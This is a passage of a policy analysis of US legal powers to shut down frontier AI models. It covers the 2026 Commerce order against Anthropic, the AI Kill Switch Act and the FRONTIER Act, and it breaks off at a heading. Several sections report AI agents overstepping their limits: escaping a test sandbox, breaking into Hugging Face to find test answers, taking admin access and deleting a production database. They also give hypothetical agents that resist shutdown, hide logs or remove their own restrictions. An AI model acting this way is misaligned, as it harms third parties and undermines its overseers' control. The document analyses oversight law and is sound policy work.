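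In Posner's terms, the two sides disagreed about how much harm the order would prevent. If rival models can write the same exploit, switching off Fable prevents almost nothing, but if the bypass opens up the full abilities of Mythos, the order could prevent a great deal. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, writes that a government can either restrict only models that add to what adversaries already have, or restrict any model with a dangerous capability, since nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. Hoefer thinks agencies will drift towards the second policy because it is easier to administer, even though nearly every frontier model has some ability that officials could call sensitive.

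Officials also gave several reasons for the order, which called for different remedies. The letter cited foreign military intelligence, while Sacks cited the jailbreak. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. Semafor reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, but Anthropic said officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. A patch would fix the jailbreak but would not secure government networks, so Anthropic could not know what would end the order unless it knew which problem had to be solved.

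The claim that Anthropic refused to cooperate is harder to assess. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. The Anthropic source said that officials gave no details of the threat when they set the 90-minute deadline. Mowshowitz scorns the government's evidence but thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down first and argued afterwards, to set a useful precedent for a day when the danger is real.

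### The suspicion of retaliation

Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court. Earlier in 2026 it had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label that CEPA says the government had reserved for foreign adversaries and never applied to an American firm. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department. In March federal judge Rita Lin halted the designation and ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment in an act of political retribution, according to Raw Story's *Trump's bid to blacklist Anthropic as national security threat* (2026). The wider litigation continued in June.

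Hegseth celebrated the June order, writing that "every passing day" showed the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking abilities. An official told Axios that those models did not reach Mythos's level. That is a reasonable distinction for the model as a whole, but it does not explain the reaction to a jailbreak that produced nothing the other models could not.

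Some evidence also suggests that the order was not retaliation. Sacks denied any link with the earlier disputes and said the administration valued Anthropic's technology. The warning came from a company with billions of dollars invested in Anthropic. The Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, issued the order, and lifted it within three weeks. On 26 June OpenAI also limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. The two cases are only partly comparable, since OpenAI received a request before its launch and Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties.

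The public evidence does not show that the order was retaliation, but the government's conduct makes it hard to rule out. The letter contained no facts an outsider could check and no comparison with other models. Four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the dangerous capability was unique to one developer and whether his department had tested all models by the same standard. If it had, publishing the results would have removed much of the suspicion.

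Selective enforcement can do harm even when officials act honestly, because developers may conclude that their safety depends on staying friendly with the White House. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes how a dishonest president could do more harm. One political party might get early access to a new model before an election, or the government might hold back a model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Both examples are hypothetical, but the procedure used in June would not have exposed either.

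A public threshold would make favouritism harder. Mayer Brown notes that the bureau could add a temporary entry to its list of controlled items, specifying which capabilities concern the government. The entry would apply to every developer, and officials who enforced it against only one would have to explain why.

### The order against the six choices

| Choice | What the government did in June | Main weakness |
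|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Found an "unacceptable risk" of use by foreign military intelligence | The letter gave no supporting facts |
| Decision-maker | The Commerce Secretary signed, after White House officials dealt with the company | No technical body had to agree |
| Measures | Required a licence for every foreign user | The company could comply quickly only by shutting out everyone |
| Duration | Kept the order in force until a later letter changed it | Nothing forced officials to look at the evidence again |
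| Renewal | Needed none, and reserved the power to reimpose the controls | A change in "circumstances" was enough |
| Review | Left an internal appeal and a narrow route to court | The appeal went to a subordinate of the official who signed |

The order took the models offline about a day after Amazon's call. That speed would have been valuable if the bypass had been as dangerous as Sacks believed.

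The June order's lack of an end date was more dangerous than the short shutdown suggests. The 737 MAX grounding had no end date either, but the FAA had published its reasons. The June order ended quickly mainly because both sides wanted it to. Rozenshtein thought the government feared that a long ban would shake confidence in the American AI industry. Another administration might not share that fear, or might be dealing with a company too small to affect that confidence.

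### Costs for users, defenders and allies

Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people. Legion told the court that losing access had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A company seeking an injunction has an incentive to describe its losses that way, but firms that had built products on Fable in its first three days would have had little time to arrange an alternative.

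Security specialists complained most loudly. Nearly 150 of them signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They feared that developers would remove the abilities defenders use to find and fix flaws. Moussouris said any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and the extra false alarms from Anthropic's new classifier partly support her claim. The order also took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, although Amazon's report concerned Fable's safeguards. It barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models for two weeks, when the company might have needed them to work on the problem.

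Allied governments lost access too. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing the models when they were shut down, and President Trump refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) points out that this was inconsistent with a presidential memorandum issued a week earlier. The memorandum had insisted that no company should be able to cut off an AI system on which American forces depend, yet the government made Anthropic cut off US allies.

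Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) warned that customers who cannot predict such shutdowns will turn to Chinese models. They noted that shares in one Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the order. The rise shows what investors expected, but it does not show that customers had switched. The damage to trust may still exceed the direct losses, because a foreign hospital or bank choosing a supplier now has to consider that Washington could shut the product off overnight.

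### Measures short of a shutdown

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a statutory agency with remedies that scale with the risk. For a narrow jailbreak, the agency could require a patch and monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to wrongdoers, the agency could limit access and require more detailed logs. A highly dangerous capability behind weak safeguards would justify temporary restrictions until the developer fixed the safeguards. Only an acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

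The agency would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim before issuing a temporary order, and 30 days to publish a full written determination. The government would carry the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. A temporary order could last longer than the June controls did, but it would be milder and based on independently checked evidence.

Three days is very little time to assess a frontier model. Rasser answers that the agency would only need to check one specific claim against tests it had run before release. That seems feasible in a case like Amazon's, where the main task was to give the same prompts to other models. The review would need a stronger institution than the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, which has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024.

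The harder problem is deciding which remedy a case calls for. Anthropic would have called Amazon's finding a narrow jailbreak, while Sacks would have called it a dangerous capability behind weak safeguards. The agency would need agreed criteria for severity, and Anthropic has proposed four: how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic has an interest in criteria that excuse minor flaws, but an independent tester could apply these to any developer's model.

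A temporary measure might also have been enough for the 72 hours. When Fable's classifier blocks a request, the system now sends it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The government could have asked Anthropic to send all security-related coding requests there while testers examined the report. Defenders would have had only the weaker model for those requests, but writers, accountants and Legion's lawyers could mostly have kept working.

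Anthropic, which later drafted its own bill, accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process. So it objected more to how the government used this power than to the government having it.

### A voluntary review that became hard to refuse

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models qualify. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing an AI model.

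The Center for American Progress sees a stark contradiction between that promise and the order against Anthropic. The contradiction is clear politically but less clear legally. Section 3(c) limits only what officials may read into that part of the executive order. It does not take away the powers they already have under export law, and the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause is meant to address that gap.

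Anthropic could not have avoided the shutdown by using the new review, because it did not yet exist and agencies had 60 days to create it. The company had, however, tested Fable's safeguards with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute before the launch. A developer that cooperates before release will want to know what kind of later finding can undo the result, and the executive order does not seem to specify this.

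After June, refusing a government request became much riskier. An official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite "optimal". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the company to release the model more widely. The government reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, so outsiders could not see what standard a model had to meet.

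## The AI Kill Switch Act: orders after an incident, with no end date

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, three weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic. The bill would give the government a power designed specifically for shutting down AI systems. It would require the largest AI companies to maintain a working off switch, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it. The Secretary could act only after an incident had happened, so the power is narrower than the sponsors and the press often describe, but the order would have no end date.

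### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents running on those models escaped a test environment meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Nobody had told them to do this. Agents running on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the intrusion, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its network on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day and told the public on 21 July. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported unauthorised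 access to some internal datasets and credentials but said it had found no tampering with the public models it hosts. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the research model (OpenAI, 2026).

Lieu and Moran cite the incident as a reason for their bill. But the draft on Lieu's website is date-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's announcement, which may explain why the bill fits the incident poorly.

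### Who must have an off switch

The bill applies to companies that operate an AI system and offer it to others, if developing the system used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The bill can cover a company that sells a product built on someone else's model. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, notes that many state bills cover only the models themselves. She expects the revenue test to exclude ordinary businesses that only use a chatbot.

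The revenue test may also exclude a developer's newest models, which are often its most capable. The bill does not make clear whether the test applies to each model separately or to a whole product line, such as Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025 and, if tested separately, would fall outside the law until at least January 2027. There would be no gap if the test applied to the whole Claude line.

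The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* objects that revenue and computing power are poor measures of danger. That is true, since a cheaply trained model can be dangerous too, but with fixed numbers companies at least know in advance whether the law applies to them. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and it could use those updates to cover new models.

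Within the same 90 days, the department would have to issue a rule requiring companies to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing answers;
- end users' access to it;
- cut off particular accounts or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

A company with a hosted model can already do most of this, as Anthropic showed in June, but Bhargava expects developers to object because building the controls into existing systems would be costly. The department would also have to consider requiring milder tools, such as throttling, but could decide against them. CISA would publish voluntary standards for shutting a model down, but these are not due until 180 days after enactment, so companies might have to build their shutdown controls before the standards are available.

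### Four kinds of incident

The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The U.S. House of Representatives text lists four kinds:

| Kind of incident | Must it cause harm? | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down | No | An agent blocks the command that would stop it |
| Conduct the developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Yes | A model managing a power grid causes a long blackout |
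| The system's concealment of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No | An agent deletes the logs of what it has done |
| Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | No | An agent removes its own safety restrictions to finish a job faster |

Three of the four kinds of incident require no harm, although news reports tend to mention the deaths and the $100 million. Loss of control is especially broad. One of the bill's examples is a system that disobeys instructions in a "high-stakes context", which the bill does not define. In *AI is already too powerful*, Congressman Lieu (2026) describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's production database in April while trying to fix a mismatch in credentials. If the company behind such an agent met the size tests, the Secretary could plausibly call that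 a loss of control, even though nobody would consider shutting down a leading model over it.

The trigger is therefore easy to meet once something has gone wrong, but impossible to meet beforehand. If a criminal group planned to use a model in an attack next week, the Secretary could not issue an order, because the model itself would not have caused damage, resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let an official act on a risk.

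Many descriptions of the bill leave out that orders can come only after an incident. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes orders against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", and Lieu's article describes orders against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". A Politico report reproduced in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) refers to models the government "deems too dangerous". The bill mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only in a passage about the tools companies might have to build.

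The sponsors also say the bill addresses the problem behind the June order against Anthropic. But the bill probably would not have authorised that order, because officials did not publicly identify any incident that met its definition. The bill would not change export law, so officials worried about a future jailbreak could send another letter like Lutnick's.

### Would the Hugging Face incident count?

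The events at Hugging Face look like a loss of control, since the agents broke into another company's systems against OpenAI's wishes. They do not seem to meet the damage test, because nobody died and neither company has reported losses close to $100 million. The larger obstacle is that the bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses.

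CyberScoop's article concludes that the bill excludes the kind of event that prompted it. A government lawyer could reply that the agents were no longer part of a test once they left the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. That reading seems sensible, but the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it doesn't define. OpenAI could argue that its test continued wherever the agents went.

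It is also unclear whether the bill covers the research model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) states that covered systems are those a company offers to others, but the bill defines "covered technology" only by the cost of the computing power. The requirement to offer the technology to others appears in the definition of a covered company. If OpenAI qualified because of its commercial products, the Secretary's powers might also cover its unreleased models. OpenAI would argue that both definitions have to refer to the same system.

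An earlier event fits the bill's terms better. By OpenAI's account, the agents first accessed the internet without authorisation on 26 May, during work on training runs, and an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. The exclusion for testing might not apply, because training is not obviously testing. If the bill had been law and covered the research model, OpenAI might have had to report the activity by mid-June, about four weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. A report might have prompted someone outside the company to ask whether the test environment was secure.

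The drafters could settle the main question by ending the testing exclusion as soon as a system acts outside its controlled environment. Companies could still provoke bad behaviour in a sealed laboratory without having to report every instance.

### From the order to the courthouse

The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but would not need their consent. The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill does not require the Secretary to try a milder measure first, although Lieu describes the response as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". Starting with throttling would make little sense if a model were attacking a water system, for example. A company could still argue that an immediate shutdown was disproportionate.

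| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The order takes effect. As soon as practicable, the company must carry it out, preserve the weights and activity records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied |
| By the end of day 2 | The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile |
| Within five days of that request | The Secretary rules. If the Secretary does not answer, the request fails |
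| By day 60 | The company may ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order |
| No fixed date | The department checks compliance, and the Secretary reports to Congress on the incident, the company and the measures ordered |

A company that used its full 48 hours would have an answer by day 7, with silence counting as a refusal. Pilots who lose a certificate get a review about as quickly, but from a separate agency. Under the bill, the Secretary would review his or her own decision and could refuse without giving a reason. The D.C. Circuit would be independent, but the bill gives it no deadline. Appeals courts can generally pause an agency's order while they consider a case, so a company with a strong argument might get relief before a final judgment.

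The bill gives these rights only to the company that receives the order. A customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June shutdown, would need another legal basis for its claim.

A company that failed to maintain an off switch could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order up to $20 million a day. The department would have to offer a hearing before imposing either penalty, but not before issuing the order. For a company that just met the revenue test and earned $500 million a year from its model, $20 million is about 15 days' revenue. If the model earned more than $7.3 billion a year, or $20 million a day, the company could lose more in revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines by defying the order. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, and defying a court is much riskier than paying a fine.

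The bill excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a faulty reporting form, but read literally, the clause also covers an off switch that fails during an emergency. It should exclude failures to carry out an order.

### What follows from having no end date

The bill sets no expiry date for an order, no deadline for the Secretary to review it, and no conditions a company must meet to have it lifted. A bar on renewing orders would make no difference, because the Secretary would never need to renew one.

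The lack of an end date is more serious because the bill's trigger is a past incident rather than a current risk. If the order were based on risk, the company could fix the flaw and argue that the official's finding was no longer true. Repairing the model can't change the finding that an incident occurred. The company's best argument would be that a shutdown is no longer proportionate once the danger has passed.

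A company that fixes its model might have nowhere to argue that an order under the AI Kill Switch Act should be lifted. Suppose it takes four months to retrain the model, and independent testers confirm that the fault is gone. Its right to ask for reconsideration would have ended after two days, and its right to go to the D.C. Circuit after 60. The company could still ask the Secretary informally to lift the order, and perhaps sue under general administrative law if the Secretary refused, but that would be slower and less certain than using a right written into the bill.

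An order without an end date would also give the government a strong bargaining position. The promises Anthropic made in June to get its models back may have been sensible, but a Secretary of Homeland Security could use the same position to extract concessions unrelated to the incident.

A short deadline would be risky because engineers may still not understand after 90 days why a model resisted a shutdown. As in the pesticide and mining laws, the order could expire on a set date unless the department had begun a hearing, where the company could show that its repair works.

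### Would an off switch help attackers?

CyberScoop's article compares the required controls to the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls and data but gave the government built-in access. In 1994 researchers found a serious flaw that let others exploit the design. By this analogy, requiring a way to shut down American AI systems would create a weakness that hostile governments and criminals would try to use.

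The comparison with the Clipper chip is weaker than it looks. The article acknowledges that the chip endangered the secrecy of messages, whereas an AI off switch endangers the availability of a service. The bill also gives the government no key or direct connection to the model. The Secretary orders the company to act, and the company's own staff carry out the order. Anyone who runs a hosted model already has to be able to turn it off.

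An off switch still carries some danger, because a control that can cut off every customer in seconds is more useful to an intruder than a procedure that takes ten engineers an afternoon. The intruder might also be the AI system itself. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, so a switch on the same network might not have been safe from them. An off switch should run on separate systems and need more than one person to operate it. The binding part of the bill doesn't require this, although CISA could when it writes the rules.

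Lieu answers that factories, subways, power grids and jet skis have kill switches, and that regulators routinely recall contaminated food and defective cars. These comparisons show that off switches are normal, but they are less relevant to a national shutdown. A factory switch stops one machine, and drivers can usually keep using a recalled car until a garage repairs it. Lieu's closest comparison is a stolen iPhone, which its owner can erase remotely, but that also affects only one device.

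### Businesses that depend on the model

CyberScoop's article also warns that banks, power grids and water systems increasingly rely on AI agents, so a shutdown could spread the damage it was meant to stop. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* raises a similar concern about business continuity.

The bill deals with this only in part. When the department writes the rule on off switches, it must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move users to a backup or an earlier version. But the section on emergency orders does not mention infrastructure, and users would hear about an order only after the Secretary had issued it. A hospital would have to rely on the Secretary to consider its needs when judging whether an order is proportionate. Unlike the Center for AI Policy's 2025 proposal, the bill would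 not compensate innocent users.

Customers could protect themselves from a government shutdown of a commercial model by having an open-weight model ready to run on their own machines. After the break-in at Hugging Face, its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and it advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an incident. Smaller organisations may not have the hardware or staff to do this.

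CyberScoop's article argues that foreign governments may also hesitate to use American AI agents with a required off switch, a worry the June order had already raised. A published trigger and a right of appeal might reassure some foreign buyers, but an order with no end date would not.

### Can an order arrive in time?

The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) imagines a rogue AI that disables air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. In that scenario, the company could no longer carry out an emergency order. The article argues that Congress should require rigorous testing and secure design instead of a kill switch. Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

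The July incident was less extreme, and an off switch would probably have worked. The agents were running on models under OpenAI's control, and OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day its alert went off. But the agents had gone from finding exposed credentials to gaining wide access inside Hugging Face between 10 and 12 July, a week before that alert. No official could have issued an order in time because nobody in government or at OpenAI knew what was happening. The bill's 15-day reporting deadline would not have helped either. Counted from the alert, it would have fallen on 3 August, almost two weeks after OpenAI told the public.

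OpenAI could have stopped the test earlier, but its staff misjudged the danger. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working towards systems that stop a model automatically. In the first hours of an incident, measures like these are likely to matter more than anything the Secretary could do.

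A government order could be more useful later, when the company wants to restart. In early July OpenAI fixed some of the flaws its agents had exploited and restarted its tests. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. An outside official with the power to delay that restart might have insisted on a better explanation of what had gone wrong. The bill would support this kind of order well if its testing exclusion did not block it.

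### Who decides, and what they may shut off

The AI Kill Switch Act is clear about who decides, but not about Klaassen and Frazier's other questions about kill switches. The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide, acting through the director of CISA, and neither the officials consulted nor Congress would have a veto.

The bill is less clear about what goes offline and when a shutdown is justified. An order applies to a "covered technology", which could mean one version of a model, every version, or a whole product with several models inside it. The Secretary would also have to judge whether a model had concealed an "intention", although experts disagree about whether AI systems have intentions and how anyone could detect them. CyberScoop's article criticizes the bill for giving CISA too much discretion over what counts as a risk. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under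 new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would write rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers, but under the bill's text CISA could redefine only the companies and the technology. The four kinds of incident would stay as Congress wrote them, which limits the agency's discretion, though their vague wording still leaves it some.

Lieu replies that the alternative is worse. In June, he argues, Washington had to improvise with a trade law that defined no risk thresholds and offered no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he wrote. That is a good argument for having a statute, but it does not explain why this one sets no end date for orders or why it leaves the older trade law available.

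The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut down their systems. As the sponsors describe it, the question was about that capability, so the result does not show that voters want the Secretary to have an open-ended power to order shutdowns.

### Progress in Congress

The bill, now H.R. 9917, went to the House Homeland Security Committee and was still there in late November 2026, apparently unamended. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January; otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. On 18 November House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-ranking post, so he will help set the agenda when they take control of the House in January. Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*,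 reported on 8 December that Lieu was still promoting the bill while preparing a wider one on AI safety.

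## The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders: a finding of imminent risk, limited to 45 and 90 days

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the day the AI Kill Switch Act reached the House. The FRONTIER Act's strengths are roughly the opposite of the Kill Switch Act's. The Secretary of Commerce could act on a danger before anything had gone wrong, and every order would expire. But the Secretary could renew a final order repeatedly, so how much the time limits constrain this power depends largely on what each renewal requires.

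The emergency power was a late addition. About seven weeks before the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan published a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists provisions on audits, whistleblowers, job training and liquid cooling for data centres, but no power to suspend a model. The June order against Anthropic came about a week after the draft, which may well explain why the power was added.

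### Which risks count

The U.S. House of Representatives text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of these ways:

- the model gives help that is not publicly available with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
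- with no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The list does not include ordinary accidents. If a model that manages a power grid miscalculated demand and 60 people died in the blackout, the Secretary could not suspend it under this bill, because the blackout was neither an attack nor an escape. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover that blackout.

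The bill also excludes information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, unless the other source is a general-purpose AI model. That exception would have weakened Anthropic's main defence in June, that rival models could write the same exploit. Without the exception, the first company to release a dangerous model would give every later company an excuse. Anthropic could still argue that help which several public chatbots provide is "publicly available" under the weapons clause, and the bill does not settle the question.

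The word "imminent" adds little, since it requires only that the risk be "present or impending". The main limit on the power is therefore the requirement that the risk be "foreseeable and material", which the bill leaves undefined. A 1% chance of a $1 billion attack is an expected loss of $10 million, which a large developer might earn in half a day. One Secretary might consider that loss immaterial and another intolerable. Neither would have to weigh the model's benefits, whereas the Environmental Protection Agency must weigh those of a pesticide.

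### The auditor's 72 hours

The bill would give the Secretary one regular source of warnings. Every "very large" developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. A developer counts as very large if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor could see the company's unredacted records, question its staff and examine models used only internally. It would report at least every six months.

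The auditor must refer a model to the Secretary after determining that the model's safeguards are inadequate, meaning that its catastrophic risks outweigh its expected benefits, and that this poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The referral must be made as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours of that determination, though weeks of testing may come before it. The Secretary does not have to act on the referral or explain a decision to ignore it.

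The developer chooses its auditor, which gives the auditor a commercial reason to hesitate before raising an alarm. However, the department must revoke the licence of an auditor who approves models that turn out to be poorly protected, unless the auditor had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. The bill's immunity clause shields auditors from nearly all lawsuits over an actual catastrophe, but it does not clearly cover a developer's lawsuit over a false alarm. An auditor in doubt would therefore face less legal risk by staying quiet.

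The top tier contains roughly five companies, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (Parshall, 2026), an analysis from the Canary Institute for AI Policy. The emergency power covers many more, since it applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies below the top tier would report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would not have to pass the reports on. Parshall also notes that the department would get no subpoena power, so it would have to rely on what developers volunteered. The Secretary might have trouble checking a tip like Amazon's if it concerned a smaller developer with no auditor.

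Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, wants a developer to count as very large if it passes either the revenue or the spending threshold. Otherwise a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything, without needing an auditor. King also objects that the Under Secretary may raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, a company could build a dangerous model with less computing power than that, and the emergency power would not apply to it.

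The auditors would also start late. The department would have six months to write licensing rules, and developers would then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire an auditor. The section on emergency orders has no such delay, so the Secretary could have the power to issue them for a year or more before any auditor was in place to send a warning.

### Two kinds of order

| | Provisional order | Final order |
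|---|---|---|
| Basis | A preliminary determination | A written finding with facts and reasons |
| Technical assessment | Optional | Compulsory if the Secretary has published relevant test methods |
| What must come first | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent | A provisional order still in force, and a hearing decision or an expired deadline for requesting one |
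| Longest duration | 45 days | 90 days, with unlimited renewals |
| Publication | Optional | Compulsory, with redactions |
| Review by a court | Only certain constitutional claims | Yes, in the federal district court in Washington |

Every order must name the developer and the model, describe the danger with reasonable particularity and set a timetable for compliance. If the developer could remove the danger, the order must describe how. Every order must also state the criteria for lifting it, which Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic did not do.

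The Secretary can restrict some users, purposes or channels of access and leave the rest alone, or allow a model to run only with specified safeguards. An order might stop customers from retraining a chatbot, for example, while the public went on using it. The Secretary must lift any part of an order that is not needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk, which comes close to requiring the mildest measure that would work, although the bill does not expressly require that. A developer can apply on the first day to have such parts lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

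Parshall thinks the power over internal use matters a great deal because the most capable models are running inside the labs, as OpenAI's research model was during the Hugging Face intrusion. The emergency section doesn't exclude testing, so the Secretary could have stopped OpenAI from restarting its tests in early July if someone had told the department about the first escape and the Secretary had found a risk on the required scale.

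Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order still applies to a model after it is retrained, compressed or merged with other models. It also covers later models that the developer trains largely on the suspended model's outputs. A company could not avoid the order by relaunching the model under a new version number. But a repaired version would also stay suspended until the Secretary lifted the order. The developer's next model might be suspended too, since companies often train new models on the outputs of old ones. An order that stopped all development could forbid the retraining needed to fix the problem, so a careful Secretary would exempt repair work.

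The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. It does not bind a stranger who downloaded the weights before the order, or a rival that trains its own model on the suspended model's answers.

### Hearings and courts

A developer has ten days after receiving a provisional order to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The department must hand over all the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Adequate evidence is a low standard. The federal rules for suspending contractors define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. The duty to disclose has no exception for classified intelligence, so it could cause trouble if the first warning came from a spy agency.

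Missing the deadline would hurt the Secretary, because the provisional order lapses on day 45 and, if a developer has requested a hearing on time, the Secretary cannot issue a final order before deciding the case. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, the Secretary wins automatically by ignoring a company's request.

Until there is a final order, courts can hear only claims that the emergency section or the Secretary's authority under the Act is unconstitutional. Once the order is final, the developer can sue in Washington. The court must set a schedule within ten days and proceed as quickly as it can, but the order stays in force unless the judge pauses it. The judge can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Either side then has 30 days to appeal.

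Read literally, the bill gives courts no power to review a provisional order that never becomes final. A Secretary could shut a model down for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend it before a judge. If the shutdown cost the developer a hypothetical $20 million a day, the total would be $900 million. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so they would have fitted within this period.

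A company that believed the Secretary was punishing it for its political views would have particular trouble getting a hearing, because it would be challenging one order and not the section as a whole. A judge might hear the case anyway, since courts require very clear language before they read a statute as barring constitutional claims. But pesticide makers can go to court as soon as they receive an emergency suspension, and it is hard to see why AI developers should have to wait.

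### An order from day to day

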